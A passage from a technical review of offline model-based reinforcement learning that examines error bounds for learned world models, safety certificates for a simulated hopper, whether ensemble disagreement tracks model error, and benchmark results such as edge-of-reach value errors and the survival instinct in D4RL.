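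How much data would that take? Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a study of when an agent may rely on its world model, give a sufficient number for a world with finitely many states. With $D$ states, $m$ state–action pairs and a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, the error at every pair is at most $\alpha$ after

$$n = \frac{D\ln 2 + \ln(4m/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

samples of each pair. For a toy world with 10 states and 20 pairs, at 95% confidence, $n$ comes to about seven trillion. Nearly certain transitions need less, since three million trials without a surprise are enough to put the rate of surprises below one in a million. But that is three million trials of one posture with one set of torques, and a typical D4RL recording has a million steps in total.

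Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, found the same growth in error when they replaced large probabilistic models with approximate ones. In *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021), the error allowance grows linearly with the number of steps. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains that one such bound tends towards 1 over long times because it assumes the largest possible error throughout, even for runs that have already reached the goal state and can add no further error. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) constructed an example that attains a related bound for reaching a state with no time limit. Such worst cases therefore exist, though a particular robot may be far from one.

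A builder who knows where the model errs can bound the failure probability more tightly. Zhu and colleagues bound the gap between real and modelled returns by summing, over all steps, the model's average error at the states the policy visits. If the only reward is one point for having failed by the end, the expected return is the failure probability, and their theorem limits the gap to the sum of the average total variation errors. Suppose the model errs by 0.001 when the foot lands, on one step in 50, and by almost nothing on the others. The sum over 1,000 steps is then about 0.02, instead of the 1 obtained by assuming an error of 0.001 at every step. Their average is over states that the policy reaches on the real system, which an offline builder can't sample. MOPO's telescoping lemma gives a matching result that averages over states the policy reaches in the model.

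### A few risky actions

That last version is a soft bound on failure, in which every simulated step adds its estimated error to the risk and no step ends the run. The bound is valid wherever the estimate never understates the true error. So soft pessimism can support a certificate in principle, but MOPO uses its error estimate to penalize reward instead of adding it to the risk.

Yu and colleagues see a possible advantage in the softer penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky steps. Those steps are sensible for average reward, but they may account for most of the probability of failure. With the penalty weight from MOPO's proof, a total variation error of 0.05 on an early step incurs a penalty of 9.9 points. If a lunge through an unfamiliar lean earns 15 points more than the cautious route, the policy will lunge, even though the robot's chance of falling may be five percentage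 points higher than the model predicts. The lower bound on average reward still holds, but nobody decided that 15 points justified the added risk of a fall.

A hard boundary doesn't allow this trade. It also needs a reliable error estimate only inside the known region, whereas the soft sum needs one everywhere the policy goes, including places without data. Fang and colleagues cut off runs in their hybrid method for this reason, although a hard boundary does fail if the detector wrongly marks a bad region as known. Their theorem has a separate term for the probability of ever entering the cut-off region. A safety certificate needs a similar probability, but theirs is for the best possible policy and is used to bound lost reward.

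The hard version can also be checked in use before the robot fails, because the coupling argument limits how often the real robot enters the unknown region as well as how often it fails. If a certificate allows one entry in a thousand episodes and the robot makes five in its first hundred, at least one assumption is almost certainly wrong, even if the robot hasn't fallen.

The drawback is that a hopper that briefly leaves the known region counts as failed even if it would have recovered. A policy that leaves the region on one step in a thousand, on average, has a $\hat q_H$ of about 63% over a full episode, even if every excursion is harmless. If the recording is narrow, the hard bound may certify only the recorded behaviour.

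### Errors in probability and errors in metres

For the hopper, the bound can't distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones, which is a worse problem than a large $\alpha$. The simulator is deterministic, so a Gaussian prediction has a total variation error of 1 everywhere. Every state-action pair therefore counts as unknown, and $\hat q_H$ is 1 for every policy, including one that never falls.

Total variation is a harsh measure of model error because it ignores what the error affects. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can have a total variation error of 1 and still give exactly the right value for every policy. This would happen if the model's only mistake were always getting the colour of the floor wrong, and colour affected neither the rewards nor the motion. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error can change which action looks best when two are nearly tied.

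Error can instead be measured as a distance between states, as in the Wasserstein version of MOPO. That version relies on an unverifiable assumption about how smoothly value changes, which a failure bound can avoid by using a safety margin. If the policy keeps the predicted tilt below 0.195 radians and the prediction is wrong by at most 0.005, the real tilt stays below the limit of 0.2 on the next step.

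Over many steps, the builder still needs smoothness, but this time the motion must be smooth. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies existing errors by at most a factor $L$. After $H$ steps the error is at most $\varepsilon(L^H-1)/(L-1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ radians and $L = 1.01$, this bound is 0.017 radians after 100 steps, which a margin could absorb, but about 210 radians after 1,000 steps, which is meaningless.

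Feedback helps, because a controller that measures the real state can correct the drift. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) plans a path through a region where the model is trustworthy and uses a controller to keep the robot within a proven distance of that path. If no obstacle lies within that distance, the robot is safe. The method assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic, and it finds the trustworthy region from a limit on how fast the model's error can change between points (a Lipschitz constant). If the error is 1 millimetre at a recorded point and can grow by at most 1 millimetre per centimetre, then five centimetres away it is at most 6 millimetres. The guarantee depends on a valid estimate of that constant. A robot's motion can change abruptly depending on whether its foot catches the floor or just misses it, and no finite recording can rule out such a jump between two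 recorded points.

The bound on the probability of failure still grows with the horizon. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) assumes a model that is accurate to within a set error except with probability $\delta$, and its safety argument can fail with that probability at each step. Over an episode of $H$ steps the total may reach $H\delta$, so keeping it to 0.001 over 1,000 steps again requires a $\delta$ of one in a million. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) likewise uses a Lipschitz constant to turn an error radius into a margin, and notes that guaranteeing zero failures would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

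### HALT exists only in the model

When the simulated hopper meets an unknown pair, the program moves it to HALT and the run ends, but the real hopper is still leaning. The failure bound remains true because it already counts the episode as a failure, but it does not describe what happens next. If the policy enters the unknown region in 2% of episodes, the builder cannot certify a failure rate below 2% without a fallback, which is another behaviour that takes over at the boundary.

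Suppose the fallback fails with probability at most $f$ from any point where it might take over. The same coupling then gives

$$p_H \le \hat p_{\text{known}} + f\,\hat p_{\text{entry}} + H\alpha + D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0),$$

where $\hat p_{\text{known}}$ is the model's probability of failing inside the known region and $\hat p_{\text{entry}}$ is its probability of reaching the unknown one first. With 2% entries and a fallback that fails at most once in twenty uses, the contribution from the unknown falls to 0.1%. However, the world model can't supply $f$, because the fallback starts exactly where the model has no guarantee.

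A robot arm bolted to a factory floor may have a good fallback, because it can stop, and engineers can test its brakes at different speeds and loads without any learned model. The detector still has to react in time, since an arm moving at one metre per second covers ten centimetres in a tenth of a second. The boundary must lie far enough inside the safe region for the brakes to stop the arm in time. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying and land it in conditions that the detector has just flagged as unfamiliar. That fallback therefore needs its own safety case. The hopper is more like the aircraft, because it falls if its torques are switched off.

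The shortage of data that makes a fallback necessary also makes it hard to learn one. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) trains a separate recovery policy for robot manipulation in advance and keeps it fixed during later practice because failure data are limited. Switching to a fallback also changes which situations the system encounters. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses a world model to filter a robot's actions, acknowledges that its statistical calibration can fail if the calibration data don't include recovery actions. A certificate for the original policy therefore doesn't automatically cover the policy combined with its fallback. Certifying the combination requires data that include cases where the fallback takes over.

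## Does ensemble disagreement measure how wrong the model is?

The bounds on reward and failure both need a warning wherever the model is badly wrong, and so does a fallback, which has to take over in time. In practice, this warning usually comes from disagreement within an ensemble. *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives the standard view that high disagreement signals extrapolation beyond the training data. A certificate also needs low disagreement to guarantee a small error.

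### Why separately trained networks disagree

A neural network usually has more weights than its data can determine. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the predictions fit the recording. Five networks with different starting weights therefore make similar predictions at the recorded postures, but at other postures each network's predictions still depend partly on its starting weights.

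Suppose each ensemble member is a linear model, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every recorded example. Training corrects $w_1$ but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ has no effect on the recorded predictions, so each member keeps its random starting value of $w_2$. At a new input with $x_2 = 1$, the members disagree by the spread of those starting values. If the starting values average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true $w_2$ is 5, the disagreement is 0.1 and the error is about 5. If the starting values were ten times as spread out, the disagreement would rise to 1, but the error would still be about 5.

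*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a general version for linear models with more weights than data points. The disagreement is the starting noise carried through training, and a training option sets its scale. Epistemic uncertainty doesn't appear in the formula. If the training objective fixes a single answer, disagreement fades to zero as training continues, however much uncertainty remains. Practical ensembles fall between these two cases.

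Disagreement can still point to gaps in the data, even if its size is arbitrary. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, using a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The data contained only pulls of the first arm, which paid out half the time. The ensemble's members agreed closely about that arm and disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, a policy always chooses the first arm.

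A pessimistic builder wants ensemble disagreement to measure how wrong the model is, but it didn't in Ni and colleagues' experiment. The recording contains no pulls of the second arm, so the ensemble's estimates for that arm can't depend on how often it really pays. Ni and colleagues tried second arms that paid more than the first and others that paid less, and the ensemble's disagreement stayed the same while its error changed.

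### When every member makes the same mistake

Suppose a motor's response equals the command between −1 and 1, and stays at 1 for any larger command. The recording covers only commands between −1 and 1, and each ensemble member is a straight line through zero. Five members might have slopes of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. At command 3 they predict between 2.97 and 3.03, and their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation, is about 0.02. The true response is 1, so the error is about 2, roughly a hundred times the disagreement.

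With more recordings of the same kind, the slopes would move closer to 1 and the disagreement closer to zero, but the error would stay at 2. Adding ensemble members wouldn't reduce the error either. A test on held-out data from the same recording wouldn't reveal it, because a straight line is exactly right between −1 and 1.

This happens because every member fits a straight line to data that includes no commands above 1. If the recording reached command 3, straight lines would fit it badly and a held-out test would reveal the problem. Flexible networks would probably disagree more at command 3, but the true response could still fall outside their range of predictions.

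MOReL's detector might catch this mistake because it compares disagreement with its usual level on the recorded data, and the spread at command 3 is three times its largest value on that data. MOPO would do worse with a penalty based on the same spread, because the penalty depends on the absolute size of the disagreement. With a weight of 5, the highest in MOPO's benchmark runs, it would subtract only 0.1 from an overestimate of 2. But even MOReL's detector would be responding to the distance from the data, not to the error. If the motor's response kept rising beyond 1, the members' predictions would be right, but they would disagree by exactly the same amount.

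Both methods also fail on other gaps that all the members share. Suppose the hopper's recording comes from a dry floor, and the robot later hops on a wet one. None of the eleven numbers in its state describes the floor, so when the robot is in a familiar posture, every member receives a familiar input and predicts dry-floor motion, and disagreement stays as low as before. Some builders train each member on a different random sample of the recording. This makes the members more varied, but it doesn't help here because no sample contains a wet floor.

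Hüllermeier and Waegeman warned that a family of models may not contain a good enough function, and the straight lines are an example. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error approximation error. The spread among members of one family need not be related to this error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, also warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. It adds that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so experiments are needed to check whether it helps detect unfamiliar inputs.

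*Position* (2025) recommends treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical applications as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, because they leave out the model's bias. This matters for certificates because MOPO's proof needs an upper bound on the error. The paper suggests assessing bias separately, through held-out validation or expert knowledge. For the motor, held-out validation on the same recording doesn't reveal the problem, but an engineer who knows that motors saturate would spot it immediately.

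*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty estimates can be trusted locally if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches what actually happens. But it proves that a calibrated model of this type cannot encode bias in its spread. The paper's definition of calibration averages over cases where the model makes the same prediction, so it offers little protection against one badly wrong case among many good ones.

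### Disagreement against true error

In 2021 Lu and colleagues measured how well six uncertainty penalties tracked the true error of learned models of the hopper and the half-cheetah. Two were the penalties from MOPO and MOReL. Two were the standard deviation and the variance of the whole ensemble, which combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The last two compared the probabilities that different networks gave to possible next states.

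In the first test, Lu and colleagues trained models on one D4RL recording and tested them on recordings of the same robot under different policies. The second test targeted the model's weak points. They trained policies inside the model for 500 rounds without any penalty, starting from four random seeds, and kept the five policies whose real returns fell furthest below the model's predictions. Then they loaded each imagined state and action from those policies' simulated runs into the physics simulator, and measured how far the model's next state was from the simulator's.

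The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error. A rank correlation is 1 if the penalty puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other policies | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
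| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| MOReL's penalty | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| MOPO's penalty | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

For the hopper, the best penalties ranked errors about as well under exploitation as on ordinary data. For the half-cheetah, they ranked errors clearly worse under exploitation, which is where a builder needs them, and Lu and colleagues concluded that detecting such errors needed further work. Two robots are too few to tell which result is typical.

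Lu and colleagues also found that penalties can assign high certainty to situations far from the recorded data. This is not always a fault, since in one simulated hopper run the model predicted correctly far from the data. In the same run, it made a large error in a situation that closely resembled the data. It is a strength of the penalties that they tracked the error better than they tracked the distance.

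The errors tended to arrive in spikes, with good predictions before and after, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties could flag these spikes, which they defined as the largest 1% of errors. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a randomly chosen spike than for a randomly chosen ordinary step about 93% of the time. Its average precision was 0.25, well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but this still means that roughly three alarms in four were false, averaged over the possible thresholds. A builder who sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly every spike will also discard many sound predictions.

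### A good ranking is not a bound

A penalty that always equals one-thousandth of the true error has a perfect rank correlation of 1 with that error, even though it is a thousand times too small. Lu and colleagues chose correlations partly because correlations ignore scale, and MOPO multiplies its penalty by an adjustable weight anyway. Correlation is a reasonable way to compare penalties, but it does not show whether any of them is large enough.

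A high correlation can also hide the model's worst error. Suppose disagreement ranks 10,000 situations in order of error, except that the situation with the largest error has the lowest disagreement. The rank correlation is still 0.9994, even though the worst prediction appears to be the safest.

Recent tests show that ensemble disagreement can rank a model's errors well but greatly understate their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published world model of a four-legged robot that uses an ensemble of five and, like MOPO, lowers the reward when the ensemble's members disagree. Over 100 simulated steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. If disagreement were also the correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, about 68% of the errors would fall within it. Only 16% did one step ahead, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

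The disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 to cover 68% of errors at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368. Because the shortfall grows with the number of steps, a single increase in the penalty weight can't correct it at every length. Singh traces part of the growth to a design choice. At every step, the program gives all the members their average prediction as the next input. This removes the differences between them but keeps their shared error. When each member continued from its own predictions, the share of errors within the disagreement rose from 4.6% to 33%.

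The five members also share 89% of their parameters. MOPO and MOReL train separate networks, which should help. In models that Singh trained himself, with each member continuing from its own predictions, separate networks still covered only 48% of the errors over 100 steps, against 42% for networks with a shared core. These results come from one robot, one gait and a dataset of 10,000 steps, and Singh trained no policies. The model's makers also never claimed that its disagreement was a calibrated interval. The exact factors may not carry over to other systems, but the example shows that disagreement can have a 0.90 correlation with error and still be far too small.

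*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found a similar mismatch in networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. The ensemble's uncertainty bands were "severely overconfident", even though nine of its ten networks were accurate, with held-out errors of about 2.5%.

Away from the training data, disagreement can fail even to rank the model's errors. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors that shared an image-processing network but had different random initialisations. On a simulated half-cheetah, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error when actions came from a trained policy. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Vakalis also cites Berger and colleagues' finding that disagreement can fall during a simulated run while the physical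 error grows. This could happen if the simulated state drifts back towards states like those in the training data and the real one does not.

Agreement between models can sometimes rank classifiers accurately on unfamiliar data even when their stated confidence is badly calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how well image classifiers will do on such data, tested a method based on this agreement. The method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.926 with actual performance on one shifted dataset and 0.979 on another, although the classifiers were badly calibrated on both. Such rankings are useful for choosing between classifiers, but certifying one would also require knowing how badly it might do.

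### Why a search finds the exceptions

The tests so far have measured how often disagreement is misleading over a set of situations. But a planner picks the plan with the highest score, so one overrated plan can matter more than thousands of good predictions.

Suppose that 1% of the hopper's possible plans fail in reality but look better in the model than any sound plan, and that the detector catches 99% of these. Then 1 plan in 10,000 is wrong, attractive and undetected. If a search tries 10,000 independent plans, the probability that it meets at least one is

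$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

A more thorough search needs a better detector, because it is more likely to include a plan that is wrong, attractive and undetected. The planner will choose such a plan because it outscores every sound alternative. A planner that tries only 100 new plans at each of the hopper's 1,000 steps tries 100,000 in an episode. If one plan in 10,000 is of this kind, the probability that the planner finds at least one is 99.995%. To keep that probability at 1% for a search over 10,000 plans, no more than about one plan in a million can be of this kind.

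Real plans aren't independent. Many of the 10,000 may be small variations on the same hop, in which case the search tries fewer distinct plans than the formula assumes. But policy training moves step by step towards higher scores, so it can reach a rare error that random sampling would probably miss.

A penalty on disagreement lowers the scores of plans on which the ensemble members disagree, so the overrated plans that still score well tend to be those on which all the members make similar errors. In the motor example, a policy rewarded for a strong response would issue command 3, with a predicted response of 3 but an actual response of 1.

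Lu and colleagues trained their five policies without a penalty, so although the policies exploited the model, nothing in training discouraged high disagreement. Training with the penalty might push a policy toward places where the detector is weakest, which could lower the correlation below 0.61. It might also keep the policy closer to the recorded data, where the correlation tends to be higher. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

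The same problem arises when a builder tries several detectors and thresholds and keeps the version whose policy scores highest in the model. This selection favors any detector that misses a model error inflating the policy's score.

Discarding unreliable simulated runs can still help training. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to filter out such runs in a driving simulator. Their system earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the world-model method it builds on. It also rewarded exploration of uncertain situations, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. The system's "crash intensity" was about 25% higher than DreamerV3's, though it also drove 28% further, which may explain the difference. Either way, the results don't show that the filter reduced crashes.

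### Other detectors

Ensembles compare well with many other uncertainty methods. *RADMI* (2026) tested several methods against maps of the pixels that an image model got wrong. A deep ensemble had the highest rank correlation with these errors, at 0.568, ahead of the paper's own method at 0.496 and the simplest measure of a single network's confidence at about 0.29. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a study of fluid simulation, the largest error outside the training data wasn't at the most distant point. Most methods' uncertainty grew with distance, while the ensemble's tracked the error better. But the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data, which is where a pessimistic model has to separate the known from the unknown.

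An alternative to disagreement is to measure distance from the data directly. This works well for the motor, since command 3 is far from every recorded command. But Lu and colleagues' hopper run shows that a model can be accurate far from its data and inaccurate close to it. Vakalis tested distance on two further families of world models. On the first, distance had a rank correlation of 0.521 with the error, compared with 0.776 for disagreement. On the second, the figures were 0.140 and 0.417. An equal-weight combination of the two signals had slightly improved the ranking for the predictors Vakalis used to develop it, but it did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both new families.

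Benechehab and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single density model, a network that estimates how probable each possible outcome is. For the hopper, it would predict the eleven numbers of the next state one at a time, using those already predicted. This captures physical links between them, such as the way an angle's sine restricts its cosine. Their version of MOPO used the network's predicted spread as its penalty, and they report better performance on D4RL than with ensembles. So good policies can be trained without an ensemble. But the predicted spread is still the output of a trained network, so it can be perfectly calibrated for commands between −1 and 1 and have no particular relation to the error at command 3.

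Fang and colleagues train their energy-based detector to tell real transitions from near misses. The program slightly alters a recorded next state to make a plausible fake, then adjusts the network so that the fake gets a higher energy than the real one. They argue that this method also copes better with abrupt changes, such as a foot touching the floor, where an ordinary network tends to predict the average of two incompatible outcomes. But each fake is paired with a state and action from the recording, so training doesn't constrain the energy at command 3, and the detector has to extrapolate there too.

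For a certificate, missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. A builder could therefore mark a situation as unknown if either the ensemble's disagreement or the distance from the data is high, instead of averaging the two. At the same thresholds, this rule catches every error that either detector would catch alone, though it shrinks the known region. It would catch the motor at command 3 but still miss the wet floor, because the hopper's eleven numbers are the same there as on a dry floor.

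## Does success on benchmarks show that the pessimism is correct?

Ensemble disagreement can be many times smaller than a model's error, yet methods that base their penalties on it have trained some of the best policies on D4RL. If this success meant that the penalties were about right in practice, such a method should do at least as well once its model had no errors left to penalise.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator and leaving the rest of the training program unchanged. Copies of the true dynamics never disagree, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and their successors become zero. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises disagreement, and for RAVL, a remedy that Sims and colleagues propose. The "mixed" recordings come from many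 different policies. Walker2d is a two-dimensional, two-legged robot.

| Recording | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
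| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE scored below 20 on five of the nine recordings. It mostly still performed well on the half-cheetah. The paper gives the same mean and standard deviation for two of its recordings, which may be a copying error. Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in different proportions. MOPO failed on Walker2d's medium-expert recording as the blend approached the true predictions.

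### Values that training never corrects

MOPO's short simulated runs, which start from recorded states, stop long before the end of an episode, so the program needs an estimate of the reward still to come. A further network, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For each simulated step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the program moves the estimate towards a target:

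$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

Suppose each run lasts five steps, and no policy can get the hopper from any recorded posture to posture D in fewer than five. D can then only be the last state of a run. The program uses $Q$ at D to set the target for the posture before it, C, but never corrects $Q$ at D because no run continues from there. Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state.

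Suppose the network estimates D's value as 100 when the true value is 0, and the step from C earns 1 point. C's target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$ instead of 1. The error shrinks by only 1% with each step back, so about 95 points of it remain at the first step of the run.

Some of these errors make $Q$ too high and others make it too low, but policy training favours whatever has the highest $Q$, so it steers the robot towards the postures whose values are most inflated. The estimates can also raise each other, because one network stores all of them and raising the value at C may raise it at D. If each one-point rise at C raises D by more than about 1.01 points, the values grow without limit. The policy is then exploiting an error in $Q$, much as it would in model exploitation, even though the model is perfect.

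Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small test world where a point moves around a plane. They used the true dynamics but cut the runs from 30 steps to 10. The policy improved at first, then started moving toward places it had never tried, and eventually ignored the reward completely. When they supplied the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states during training, the policy learned the task.

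The size of the robots' $Q$ values supports the same conclusion. With a learned model and no penalty, the values on Walker2d's medium-expert recording rose above $10^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady reward is worth 100 times its size, so the model's rewards would have to be about $10^8$ per step to justify such values. The average reward in the model was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics, which would justify a value of about 400. On the half-cheetah and hopper recordings that Sims and colleagues checked, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones. Inflated rewards in the model therefore can't explain why the values grew so large.

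### Moving the pessimism to the values

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on model uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of $N$ value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', \pi(s')).$$

At an edge-of-reach state, training does not correct the networks' estimates towards a common value, so they tend to disagree and the lowest estimate is low. Where simulated runs continue, training corrects the estimates, so taking the minimum lowers the result only slightly. An extra training term keeps the networks from becoming too alike.

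RAVL scored at least 76 on all nine recordings when it used the true dynamics. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 over twelve D4RL tasks, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. A method that does not estimate model error can therefore score close to the best of the methods that penalise it.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the recording, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. MOPO's penalty correlated with the spread of RAVL's value networks, but at only 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three recordings. The collapse under the true dynamics is much stronger evidence. Even so, the conclusion may hold only for these benchmarks, where learned models are very accurate over short runs. On tasks where the robot sees only images,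 Sims and colleagues got better results by keeping an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL.

None of this contradicts MOPO's inequality. When the model is perfect, zero is an admissible error estimate, and every policy's value in the model equals its real value. But the inequality applies to complete runs, while the program maximises a $Q$ estimate pieced together from fragments of runs. A builder who took the promised return from $Q$ could therefore certify a value of ten billion for a robot that falls when the finished policy is simulated over complete episodes.

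Someone who knew the model was perfect would have no reason to stop the runs after five steps. The practical danger is that engineers gradually improve the model but keep the old settings because those settings have always worked.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high score may also come more from the recording than from the method. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, some with the true reward and others with rewards that were all zero, random between 0 and 1, or reversed in sign. They used five offline algorithms, none of which has a world model, on 15 D4RL recordings and 15 robot-arm tasks.

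Reversing the sign of the hopper's reward penalises it for staying upright and moving forward. Yet when ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, was trained on the altered rewards, its policies often hopped better and stayed up longer than the recorded ones. A few outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues explain this by two effects. Pessimism assigns a low value to leaving the recorded data, so the policy learns to stay within that data for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. The recordings also favour good behaviour. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so the long episodes are the successful ones, and in the medium recording the score is almost proportional to the length. For the spoiled rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions that ended in a fall. Falling therefore took the policy outside the data, and the best way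 to stay inside was to keep hopping, whatever the reward.

The half-cheetah is a useful comparison because all its recorded episodes last 1,000 steps, so length carries no information about quality. Policies trained on the spoiled rewards for this task were mostly no better than the recorded behaviour. The spoiled rewards also did worse than the true reward on the mixed recordings of the hopper and Walker2d, where a policy can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor.

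A penalty can train a simulated robot to hop very well without measuring the model's error. For example, the penalty could be zero for every familiar posture and prohibitive for every unfamiliar one. A safety certificate also depends on how large the model's errors are in familiar postures, and those errors add up over an episode.

Li and colleagues did not run MOPO or MOReL. They prove that both have a survival instinct under idealised conditions, and they name experiments on model-based methods as future work. For benchmarks, they suggest training every method on wrong rewards as well as the right one. If $\hat J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest return among the policies trained on the three wrong rewards, they estimate how much the recording helps by

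$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\hat J^* - J_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

If the best return is 100, the estimate is 5 when the lowest return is 80 and 1.25 when the lowest return is 20. If the estimate is high, a good score is weak evidence that the method can pursue a goal.

The survival instinct can still help with safety. If the recording contains only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, a sufficiently pessimistic method will find a policy that rarely leaves them. Li and colleagues tried this on a safety benchmark by deleting every recorded transition that had a safety cost and then training as usual. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised method for each task, though the policies still incurred high safety costs on tasks that involve moving in a circle. Their theorem shows that the probability of leaving the data shrinks with more data and more pessimism. A certificate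 would need a figure for that probability in the finished system.

### High scores without assuming the worst

Ni and colleagues went further and removed the penalty on uncertainty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models, picks one at random for each simulated run and keeps it until the run ends. The policy learns to do well on average across the models, and its memory lets it use what happens during an episode to adapt to the world it is in.

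Their two-armed bandit, where the recorded data covers only the first arm, shows what the builder gains and gives up. A heavily penalised policy never leaves that arm, which pays half the time, while a policy trained on the average tries the second arm and stays with it if it pays better. If each policy has 100 pulls and the averaging policy spends its first ten on the second arm, its expected total is 46 payouts when that arm pays 10% of the time, because it then returns to the first arm, and 90 when the second arm pays 90% of the time. The penalised policy's expected total is 50 in both cases.

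That is a good bet on average, unless the second arm breaks the machine. The cautious policy's expected return is 50 payouts whatever the second arm does, while the forecast for the averaging policy depends on the ensemble's predictions about an arm that nobody has pulled.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and describe it as on par with leading conservative methods. It averaged 80.1 on the twelve D4RL running and hopping tasks, against 83.6 for the best competing method. On NeoRL, a similar set of tasks, the scores were 64.7 and 73.3. NEUBAY scored far lower in mazes navigated by a four-legged robot, with 28.8 against 64.9 for the best competing model-based method. It had the highest average on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

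An average over models can exceed the policy's real value, so NEUBAY provides no lower bound. Its D4RL score is still within four points of the best conservative method's. A buyer who saw only the scores could not tell which of the two was designed to provide a lower bound.

NEUBAY still uses disagreement between models, stopping a simulated run when it exceeds the highest level found on the recorded data. Unlike MOReL's HALT, stopping brings no penalty, and $Q$ estimates the value of the remaining steps. Runs commonly last between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 99th percentile, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 45.1, and at the 90th percentile it fell to 22.5. The shorter runs led to severely inflated value estimates.

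This fits the explanation that Sims and colleagues gave. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 100 points in $Q$ at the end of a five-step run shifts the estimate at the start by about 95 points, but the same error at the end of a 500-step run shifts it by less than one. Long runs therefore protect against errors in $Q$, but they rely on the model for longer.

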